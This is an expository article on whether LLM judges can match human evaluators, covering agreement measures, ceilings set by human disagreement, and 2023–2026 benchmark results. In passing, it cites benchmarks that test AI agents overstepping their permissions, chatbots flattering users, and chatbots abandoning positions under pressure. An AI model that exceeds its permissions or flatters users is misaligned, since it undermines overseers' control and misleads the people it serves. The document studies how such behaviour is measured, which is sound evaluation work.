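# Can an LLM judge fully reproduce human evaluators?

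## What does it mean for an LLM judge to agree with people?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades the output of other AI systems in place of a human evaluator. LLMs also power chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer writes a prompt containing the material to grade and the criteria, and the model returns a verdict, often with a short explanation. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its common name, "LLM-as-a-judge", in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. Developers still defend their judges by showing that the verdicts match human ones.

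Human grading is slow and expensive, and graders often disagree. BLEU and ROUGE, two older and widely used metrics, count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text, which works tolerably for translation but badly for open questions with many good answers. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents LLM judges as an alternative to both, since a model can follow written criteria and grade at machine speed. According to the survey, the verdicts are now used to rank models, supply the reward signal when developers train models by reinforcement learning, and filter machine-written training data. A systematic error in a judge can therefore affect a published ranking or the behaviour of the next model.

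### Three grading tasks

In one exchange from Zheng and colleagues' experiments, a user asked what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds on the secondary market, then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, gave three variations on "increasing the money supply". Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA with chat training, gave three explained examples, covering interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred Vicuna's answer and described it as accurate, but the answer included the mistaken claim that mortgage rates may go up when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. Such purchases normally push rates down.

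A developer could put this material to a judge in three ways:

- **Pass or fail.** The judge applies a rubric, meaning written criteria, to one answer. If the rubric reads "gives three correct examples", Vicuna's answer should fail, though a grader who misses the slip about mortgages will pass it.
- **A score on a scale.** The judge rates one answer, say from 1 to 10. One careful grader might give Vicuna a 7 for clarity and another a 4 for the error.
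- **A choice between two outputs.** The judge picks the better answer or declares a tie. Almost anyone would pick Vicuna's.

Graders who disagree on rubric scores could thus all agree on which output is better, so an agreement figure from one task is little guide to agreement on another. Developers also can't safely convert between rubric scores and pairwise preferences. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may score one output 5 and another 4, yet not prefer the first when it sees them side by side. Comparison works well for small differences in quality, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred.

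### Five things a judge could reproduce

To say whether a judge agrees with people, we have to specify which people, and what about their ratings the judge should match (the target). Suppose a human panel of five grades Vicuna's answer against the rubric. Three people overlook the mistake and pass the answer, while two notice it and fail the answer. The items the panel labels make up the validation set, on which the developer checks the judge before using it. If the judge passes Vicuna's answer, whether it agrees with the panel depends on the target.

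| Target | Full agreement requires | The judge's "pass" on this answer |
|---|---|---|
| One person's ratings | The same rating as that person on every item | Right for three of the people, wrong for two |
| A randomly chosen panel member's rating | The same rating as whichever member the draw picks, on every item | Right with probability 60% |
| The pooled label (here, the majority's rating) | The majority's rating on every item | Right |
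| The whole distribution of ratings | The panel's proportions on every item, here 60% pass and 40% fail | Wrong, unless the judge also reports its uncertainty |
| The correct answer | The rating that the facts support | Wrong |

A judge that matches a group's majority label can still disagree with many of the group's members. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 32 trained annotators to choose between two chatbot responses, with "neutral" as a third option. Individuals disagreed with the majority label on 20% of the items about harmlessness and 23% of those about helpfulness, so a judge that always gave the majority label would disagree with individuals equally often. Fitting the judge to a particular person helped somewhat. On harmlessness, the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, rose from 48% to 58% when its prompt included eight of that person's earlier choices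 and the reasons they had given. The researchers did not ask the annotators to grade the same items again later, so we don't know how often they would have repeated their own choices.

Zheng and colleagues measure agreement with a random panel member, defining it as the probability that a randomly selected judge and a randomly selected person give the same verdict on a randomly selected question. Any split in the panel therefore limits the agreement a judge can reach. When people divide three to two on an item, no verdict can match more than 60% of them. The average of these limits over all items is the agreement ceiling, the highest agreement any judge could reach with a random panel member.

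Most developers avoid the problem by pooling the ratings. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Several people rate each item, the developer combines their ratings into a single "gold label" by a rule such as majority vote, and the judge's score is how often it agrees with those labels. A judge could in principle match every label, because pooling removes the disagreement. But the label depends on who is on the panel as well as on the item. If one of the three people who passed Vicuna's answer had spotted the error, the pooled label would have changed to "fail" with no change in the answer or the judge. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, cite a study that collected 100 ratings per item for selected items from two well-known language data sets. The majority label differed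 from the original for 25% of the items from one set and 32% from the other. A judge that matched all the original labels would have disagreed with the larger panel on those items.

Lyu and colleagues test whether a judge reproduces the full distribution of human ratings. For each item, they compare the share of annotators who chose each rating with the probability the judge assigns to it. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is zero when the two distributions are identical and about 0.83 when they do not overlap at all. If a judge assigns a probability of 1 to a pass for Vicuna's answer and the panel splits 60 to 40 in favor of a pass, the distance is about 0.40, even though the judge matches the majority. This target is demanding and also uncertain, since five ratings, or even a hundred, give only an estimate of how a wider population would divide.

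Some questions have a correct answer whatever the panel thinks. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, built a test from difficult questions of this kind in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They had one model answer each question several times, checked the answers against known solutions, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one, which gave 350 pairs. They did not use crowd workers' preferences as the standard, because people short of time tend to favour the response that looks more plausible or is longer. Medical statisticians have separate words for agreement with a correct answer and agreement between people. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* uses "validity" for a rater's agreement with a gold standard and "reliability" for agreement between raters without one. The two differ on Vicuna's answer, where a judge that got the economics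 right would lose marks for disagreeing with the majority.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same rating. It doesn't correct for agreement by chance, and it can be high even when the raters never agree on where a rare category applies. In Artstein's example from biology, annotators had to find the passages of a text that rename a gene. About 200 of some 19,000 words and symbols belonged to such passages. If two annotators each marked 200 words and symbols, with none in common, they would still agree on 98% of the text.

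Chance-corrected measures try to remove the luck. The best known for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the raw agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each rater assigned ratings at random but gave each rating as often as they usually do. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often.

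Take a person and a judge who grade the same 100 answers, and who each pass 90 of them.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person passes** | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| **Person fails** | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge and the person give the same verdict on 83 + 3 = 86 of the 100 answers, so raw agreement is 86%. Two raters who each passed 90% of answers at random would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible, which gives (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22. It is low because the judge failed only three of the ten answers that the person failed. If each rater had passed half the answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 86% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72.

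Many critics have objected to kappa's dependence on how common each rating is. If most answers really are good, two competent raters will pass most of them, and kappa will attribute much of the agreement their competence produces to luck. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* makes this objection and adds that Cohen's model wrongly assumes that raters guess on every item. *Multi-Label Agreement (2026)* also points out that chance agreement is an assumption about how raters behave, not something observed directly. The choice of assumption can change the result greatly. Gwet's AC1, a rival coefficient, puts chance agreement in the example above at 18% instead of 82%, and so gives 0.83 for the same hundred answers.

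This problem occurs in practice with LLM judges. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR (2026)*, a test of whether AI coding agents overstep their permissions, reports kappas near or below zero for several judges whose raw agreement with human annotators was high. It attributes most of these low kappas to the rarity of violations. That explanation is mathematically sound, but the results are still poor evidence that the judges can find violations, because there were only a handful and the judges and humans differed on them. It makes sense to publish both raw agreement and kappa, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories (2026)* does, and preferably the full table of counts as well.

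Kappa can also be lower than raw agreement for reasons other than chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and warn that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of chat questions, corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. With two equally likely options, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The rest of the drop probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out every item that the human called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Zheng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. GPT-4's agreement with experts was 85% without ties and 66% with them. With a chance rate of one in three, 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49.

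Krippendorff's alpha extends chance correction to panels of any size, to incomplete data and to ordered scales. Its creator, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, designed it to show how far data from several observers deserve trust. It works with disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole data set regardless of item. For numerical scores, disagreement is usually measured as the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. Raw agreement and the basic form of kappa count the two mismatches equally. On the hundred pass-or-fail verdicts above, alpha is 0.23, almost the same as kappa, and like kappa it is sensitive to rare ratings. Alpha also gives only one number for the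 whole group. If a developer adds a judge to a panel of four people and alpha falls, that number alone does not show whether the judge is the one who disagrees with the rest.

Correlation, which researchers often report when judges give scores, measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, regardless of their level. A judge that scored every answer exactly two points below a human grader would have a perfect correlation of 1 but a raw agreement of zero. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that marks answers 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with human scores is 0.95, but its kappa is 0.45. Such a judge might rank models well, but with a fixed pass mark it would reject answers that people accept.

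The question of whether an LLM judge can fully reproduce human evaluators therefore has two parts. The first is whether the judge can ever agree completely, and the answer may depend on whether it is compared with a single grader, a divided panel, a majority vote or a known fact. The second is whether it needs to, which depends on how the developer uses the verdicts and on the consequences of the remaining disagreements.

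## How high can agreement go when people disagree with one another?

How far the agreement ceiling falls below 100% depends on how many items divide people, and how evenly.

### Calculating the ceiling

Let $p_x(y)$ be the share of people in some population who would give item $x$ the rating $y$. The judge's best choice is the most common rating, so the ceiling, averaged over all items, is

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_y p_x(y)\right]$$

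A judge can't raise its agreement on an item above the largest share $p_x(y)$ by varying its verdict. If it gives each rating $y$ with probability $q_x(y)$, its agreement is $\sum_y q_x(y)\,p_x(y)$, which is a weighted average of the shares.

Two randomly chosen people both give the rating $y$ with probability $p_x(y)^2$, so their average agreement is

$$A = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y p_x(y)^2\right]$$

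In a hypothetical set of pass-or-fail items, people are unanimous on 60%, split 80 to 20 on another 30%, and split evenly on the last 10%.

| Share of items | How people divide | Two people agree | Best judge agrees with a random person | Best judge agrees with a three-person majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 to 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 80 to 20 | 68% | 80% | 89.6% |
| 10% | 50 to 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
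| **All items** | | **85.4%** | **89.0%** | **91.9%** |

The 89.6% is the chance that most members of a three-person panel hold the more popular verdict when the population divides 80 to 20. All three hold it in 51.2% of cases (0.8³), and exactly two do in 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). In the remaining 10.4%, two or three panel members come from the minority, and the best judge misses the pooled label.

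On any set of items, the best possible judge agrees with a random person at least as often as two people agree with each other. It always gives the most common answer, and the chance that two people agree on an item, $\sum_y p_x(y)^2$, is never larger than the share of people who give that answer. So a judge can exceed the human agreement figure without having better judgement than the people it replaces, even when the highest possible agreement is well below 100%.

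In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators graded 168 images, and pairs of them gave the same grade 57.6% of the time on average. The LLM judge matched the majority grade on 67.9% of the images. Much of that difference arises because a majority grade is more stable than one person's grade. The judge agreed with individual annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. Its weighted kappa (an agreement measure that gives large differences more weight than small ones) ranged from 0.53 to 0.58 across the four annotators, while human pairs averaged 0.53.

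Developers often know how often two people agree but not how the population divides on each item. For pass-or-fail ratings the first figure still puts limits on the ceiling:

$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

The ceiling is at its upper limit if people are divided to the same degree on every item, and at its lower limit if they either all agree or split evenly on each one. In the worked example, the limits are 85.4% and 92.1%. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI systems for undesirable behaviour, pairs of annotators agreed on 88.9% of their verdicts about whether a response broke a rule, so the ceiling is between 88.9% and 94.1%. The judge agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time, which suggests that a better judge could agree with them slightly more often, but the human figure comes from only 90 comparisons and could easily be off by six points.

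Averaging the largest share in each panel overestimates the ceiling when panels are small, because a few people often agree by chance and three people cannot divide evenly. In the worked example, three-person panels would give a ceiling of 92.7%, when the true one is 89%.

### Maximum agreement and faithful reproduction

A judge that copied the human distribution exactly would pass an 80-to-20 item on four runs out of five. It would agree with people 85.4% of the time, as often as another randomly chosen person would. A developer could raise that to 89% by making the judge always give the majority verdict, but its verdicts on the 80-to-20 item would then never reflect the fifth of people who object. Choosing the judge with the highest agreement therefore favours judges that leave out minority verdicts.

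*ACORN* (2024), a study of how well language models rate explanations, tests whether a model leans towards the majority view. It replaces one randomly chosen human rater with the model and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, for the group. If alpha falls, the model departs from human judgement, and if it stays the same, the model fits within the human range. If alpha rises, the model agrees with people but leans towards the majority, so a higher alpha is not purely an improvement.

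A judge could serve both aims by predicting how people would divide, and the developer could take the most common rating whenever a single verdict is needed. Current models are not very good at predicting these splits. The best test material is ChaosNLI, a dataset from *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) with 100 labels for each of several thousand items. Most items ask whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to predict the split on 3,113 of them. It measured error as the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares, which can range from 0 to 2. Two halves of the same human panel differed by 0.158 on average, purely because each half was a sample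 of 50 people. The model's average error was about three times as large, while its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100. Lail tried only one model and one prompt design, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

### The ceiling for scores

The correlation between a judge's scores and a panel's has a ceiling of its own. Suppose that each person's score for an item equals the average score the whole pool of raters would give it, plus an independent error. The correlation between two raters is then the single-rater reliability, $R_1$. It equals the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. Averaging $k$ raters keeps those differences and divides the error variance by $k$, which leads to the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of a panel's mean:

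$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

A perfect judge would give every item the pool's average score, without error, and its scores would correlate with the panel's mean at $\sqrt{R_k}$. Two panels of the same size would correlate less well, at $R_k$, because both sets of scores would contain error.

SummEval, a widely used collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries, shows how much this matters. Three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, puts the experts' single-rater reliability on coherence at 0.559. The formula gives 3 × 0.559 / (1 + 2 × 0.559) = 0.792 for all three together, and the square root of that is a ceiling of 0.890. If the developer compared the same perfect judge with only one expert, the correlation would be 0.75, and with a panel of ten it would be 0.96. The ceiling also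 depends on what the experts are rating:

| Quality | Reliability of one expert | Reliability of three experts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.559 | 0.792 | 0.890 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.900 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Fluency | 0.727 | 0.889 | 0.943 |
| Relevance | 0.453 | 0.713 | 0.845 |

These ceilings are probably too high. The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores during the second. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds. Some of that rise may reflect corrected mistakes, but if the experts also moved towards one another's errors, those errors are no longer independent and the formula counts them as signal. High reliability also doesn't show that a panel is measuring the right thing. SummEval's crowdworkers were reliable too, yet their scores barely correlated with the experts'.

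Spearman–Brown assumes panels of equal size and equally noisy items. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, drops both assumptions. Cumlin defines the perfect predictor $\hat{Y}$ as the expected average rating of each item and proves that its correlation with the observed averages $Y$ is

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Y})}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}}$$

The variance of $\hat{Y}$ can be estimated even though $\hat{Y}$ itself cannot be observed. For each item, the variance of the individual ratings divided by their number estimates how much the average would vary if other people had rated it. Subtracting the mean of these values from the variance of the observed averages gives an estimate of $\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Y})$. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each.

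If the method works, $\rho^2$ should equal the correlation between two similar panels. Cumlin checked this by randomly splitting the raters of four collections in half. The predicted and observed correlations were both 0.80 for one set of speech recordings, 0.73 for films and 0.50 for music. For a second, noisier set of speech recordings, the predicted correlation was 0.26 and the observed one was 0.30. Both halves came from the same pool, so the check doesn't show how a different population would rate. The ceiling for the noisier recordings is low, since even a perfect predictor would correlate with half the panel at only about 0.5.

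When a judge agrees poorly with human ratings, the ceiling helps separate the judge's errors from the effect of human disagreement. Cumlin examined an automatic speech-quality scorer that had a correlation of 0.87 with human ratings overall, against a ceiling of 0.95. On clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.39 and the ceiling to 0.70. Human disagreement explains some of the drop, but the scorer's gap from the ceiling also grew from 0.08 to 0.31.

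Human disagreement sometimes explains almost none of the gap between LLM judges and human evaluators. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two LLM judges on 300 responses, and its nine human annotators had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a panel reliability of 0.996, which puts the ceiling on a judge's correlation with the panel at 0.998. Any sizeable gap between those judges and the panel was therefore due to the judges.

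### People disagree with themselves

Fitting the judge to one person removes disagreement between people, but it may not remove the ceiling, because that person could rate the same item differently next week. The formula for $C$ still applies, with $p_x(y)$ now meaning how often that person would give each rating.

Researchers seldom measure how often annotators agree with themselves. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported it. They also had 16 people label 50 texts in each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. People repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, while two different people agreed 66.7% of the time. The researchers had picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary texts.

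| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |

The first task has only two labels, so the limits from the pass-or-fail case apply. If a person's second answer is drawn independently from the same probabilities as the first, a judge given those exact probabilities could match the person's next label at most 85% of the time.

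People repeat their own judgements more consistently when they feel strongly. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own chat histories, so they were the best judges of which answer they preferred. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers also trained a model to predict strong preferences, and it was right 72.8% of the time, while an ordinary LLM judge was right 59.6% of the time. The trained model predicted people's choices about as well as people repeated them, but the sample of repeats is small and the ceiling on agreement may be well above 74%.

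When people rate the same thing twice, their scores often change only slightly. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning, and no score changed by more than a point. But in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator who rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. This case is not typical, since they were looking for inconsistencies and a greeting gives a rater little to assess. However, they also found large differences on serious content. When the same person rated the harmfulness of two prompts with equivalent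 meanings, the scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases.

Expertise makes graders more consistent, but even experts don't fully agree with their own earlier grades. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), an instructor and several students graded the same answers twice, about ten weeks apart. The weighted kappa between the instructor's two sets of grades was 0.82. The students were less consistent, and the least consistent student's kappa had a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.68.

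Lail points out that a single label from each person mixes that person's inconsistency with real differences between people. The shares $p_x(y)$ already include both, so the inconsistency does not lower the 89% ceiling in the worked example any further. It can still distort the target. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators in one data set gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A bigger panel with the same mix of people would not correct this kind of bias.

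### Disagreement as information

The ceiling on agreement is the same whether people differ out of carelessness or for good reasons, but the reason affects whether a developer should try to remove the disagreement. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) coined the term "human label variation" for plausible differences in how people label an item, as opposed to slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be valid. Plank argues that a single correct label makes sense for a question like "Does this image contain a bird?" but often not for "Is this comment toxic?"

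*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) provides the main evidence that such variation is more than noise. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked 50 people per item to indicate on a slider how likely one sentence was to be true given another. If people differed only through random error, their answers should cluster around a single value. The researchers fitted one model with a single cluster and another that allowed several, then tested both on answers they had held back. Most of the 496 items had one cluster, but about 20% had a substantial second one. The extra clusters generally helped to predict the held-back answers, which they would not do if they reflected only random error. The answer to one item depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

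Pavlick and Kwiatkowski ran a second experiment to test whether people disagreed because they filled in missing context in different ways. Raters saw single words, full sentences or a whole paragraph. Disagreement rose with more context, from a variance of 0.34 for words to 0.56 for paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat this result as preliminary because longer texts are also more tiring to read.

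Nie and colleagues found that larger panels can settle some disagreements and expose others. Three of the five original annotators said it follows that a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on is listening to music, but 93 of 100 new annotators said that it might or might not be true. The 100 annotators split evenly on whether a person gliding with a parachute is "falling to safety". Lyu and colleagues' figures of 25% and 32% for changed majority labels come from this study, and they apply to items chosen because only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The changes that Nie and colleagues found amount to about 4% and 5% of the complete original sets.

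It is hard to tell whether disagreement on a particular item reflects real differences of view, ambiguous wording or carelessness. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical framework that separates item difficulty, annotator bias and situational noise, among other things. Abercrombie and colleagues tried a simpler approach and had two researchers mark each text as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The two agreed poorly, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47, and their categories did not explain which texts people had labelled inconsistently.

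### When full agreement is possible

The argument that agreement cannot reach 100% has three premises: the judge is compared with people's ratings, those people disagree on some items, and the judge knows nothing about who will rate an item or what they said about it. If any of these premises is false, full agreement becomes possible.

If everyone would give an item the same rating, the ceiling on that item is 100%, but judges can still fall short of it. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) collected five human labels for each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. On those items, an LLM judge matched the people 93% of the time with two possible labels but 63% on a graded scale. A small panel can also be unanimous by chance. If a population splits 80 to 20, five people drawn from it at random will all agree about a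 third of the time. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) found this kind of hidden variation when it gathered new labels for items that had originally been unanimous.

On tasks with checkable answers, such as arithmetic or code that must pass a test, a developer can compare the judge's verdicts with the correct answers, so disagreement among humans doesn't limit how high the judge can score.

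Very large panels reliably find the majority view wherever there is a clear one. In the worked example, the best judge's agreement with the majority rises from 91.9% for three people to 93.3% for five and approaches 95% as the panel grows. The remaining 5% comes entirely from the evenly divided items, whose majority label is random at any panel size. Narrow majorities are hard to detect even with large panels. If a population divides 55 to 45, a panel of 101 people will show the correct majority only about 84% of the time. Nie and colleagues saw this effect when they recruited a second, separate group of 100 people for 200 items from each of their three sets. The two groups' majorities matched on 97%, 94% and 86% of the items. Averages over many ratings can be more stable than majority labels. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which measures what people think of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly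 split its human data into random halves and found that the preferences estimated from each half correlated at about 0.97.

Finally, a judge can match a fixed set of labels by luck or by memorizing them. Suppose a developer tests the best possible judge from the worked example on ten items, in the same proportions, against three-person majorities. It will match all ten labels 36% of the time. With a hundred items, the chance of matching them all falls to about 1 in 28,000. But a judge trained on the labels could reproduce any number of them, including those that a different panel would have reversed. If the developer then asked three new people to rate each item, that judge's agreement with the majority would fall from 100% to about 89%.

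## How close do LLM judges come to human evaluators today?

The first widely cited evidence that an LLM could judge about as well as a person came from MT-Bench in 2023. Zheng and colleagues gathered about 3,000 votes, mostly from graduate students, on pairs of chatbot answers to 80 questions. GPT-4 agreed with a voter 85% of the time when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included, slightly more often than two voters agreed with each other (81% and 63%). Both comparisons used individual voters, so GPT-4's agreement rates were not raised by comparing it with a pooled label. Applying the pass-or-fail formula to the 81% puts the agreement ceiling between about 81% and 89%, and GPT-4's 85% was already within that range.

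Zheng and colleagues also showed GPT-4's reasons to voters who had disagreed with it. The voters called its verdict reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. Some of them had probably missed something that GPT-4 noticed. But GPT-4 writes persuasively, and no comparison group saw equally fluent reasons for the opposite verdict, so the experiment can't show which voters recognised a mistake and which were swayed by the writing.

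### Progress since 2023

LLM judges have barely improved on MT-Bench since 2023. Norman and colleagues ran 21 models from nine providers in spring 2026 and collected about 541,000 verdicts on three benchmarks. Raw agreement with the MT-Bench voters ranged from 79% to 85%, so the best models of 2026 did no better than GPT-4 had in 2023. Judges have improved much more on JudgeBench, where only one answer in each pair is correct. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, picked the correct answer 67% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, did so 96% of the time. The difference is probably because a more capable judge finds more errors but gains little when people disagree about which answer they prefer.

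| Judge | MT-Bench: raw agreement | MT-Bench: kappa (rank) | JudgeBench: raw agreement | JudgeBench: kappa (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 (1) | 96% | 0.84 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 (2) | 96% | 0.88 (1) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85% | 0.49 (3) | 79% | 0.55 (13) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 (5) | 66% | 0.28 (20) |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0.45 (8) | 67% | 0.31 (18) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 83% | 0.43 (17) | 87% | 0.72 (5) |

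A judge's rank on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places between these two, and 11 of the 21 judges moved by at least four places across the three benchmarks. Some of this movement is noise, because the MT-Bench kappas all lie between 0.38 and 0.51, with an average gap of less than 0.01 between neighbouring ranks, so small differences can move a judge several places. Llama's fall is too large to be explained by noise, because its score of 66% on JudgeBench is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

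Raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. The average gap was 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench, a collection of better and worse responses. Differences in how ties were treated probably explain much of the MT-Bench gap, so it doesn't measure how many verdicts matched by chance. A kappa near 0.5 is also close to the figure for human experts. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) found that experts agreed on 66% of 120 MT-Bench comparisons, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.49.

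Han and colleagues found much higher agreement on a narrower task. Three trained annotators and 54 LLM judges compared each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers calculated kappa between each judge and each annotator separately, then averaged each judge's results, so they could be compared fairly with the agreement between two annotators. Pairs of annotators had an average kappa of 0.801, and the five best judges scored between 0.804 and 0.813.

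They then tested whether a judge could pass for one of the annotators, using

$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{human}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between pairs of annotators. Of the 54 judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Among those, 23 were within one standard deviation of the human mean and four were above that range, which makes 27 judges at or above the human level. This standard is fairly loose. Three annotators form only three pairs, so the standard deviation rests on three numbers. One judge with a kappa of 0.780 also received a z-score of −0.04, which implies that the human mean in this test was nearer 0.78 than 0.801. The reference answer matters too, because a judge that has one does not need to know the correct answer itself.

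Newer models did not do better on this task. Llama 3 70B, from 2024, had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.88, while GPT-5 Chat came 33rd with 0.81. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2025), Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues compared 11 models with people on JUDGE-BENCH, a suite of 20 data sets. Agreement was also uneven there, and depended heavily on which quality people were rating, their expertise, and whether a person or a model had written the text.

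### Three validations from 2026

Researchers who build a new benchmark often check its LLM judge on a small sample and report that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. *EUDAIMONIA* found a difference of about two percentage points in its first check, with kappas of 0.71 for the judge and 0.76 for people. A second study used 20 responses for each of nine rules about chatbot behaviour. Overall, the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with people on 82% of verdicts, and people agreed with one another on 87%. On whether a chatbot had presented itself as having emotions, the judge agreed with people 93% of the time, compared with 85% among people. On whether it had flattered the user, the judge's agreement was 70%, compared with 90% among people. Two other judges scored 65% on flattery. These figures are rough because each rule had only 20 responses, but the overall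 average hid a large shortfall on flattery, one of the behaviours the benchmark is meant to measure.

A judge can also agree with people as much as they agree with each other when all of them are unreliable. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026), GPT-4o judged whether a chatbot had abandoned its position under philosophical argument. Two people labelled 30 of the same items, and their kappa with each other was 0.395. The judge's kappas with them were 0.405 and 0.469. Au and Noronha reasonably attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous cases, since most of it was between neighbouring labels. Even so, agreement this low leaves us unsure which responses were capitulations.

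In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), five experts checked three kinds of verdict on equations that models proposed.

| Verdict | Judge's kappa with the experts' pooled label | Average kappa between two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Does a formula written from memory match the published one? | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Does the proposed law meet the scientific criteria? | 0.82 | 0.87 |
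| How much of a hidden law did the model recover? | 0.84 | 0.84 |

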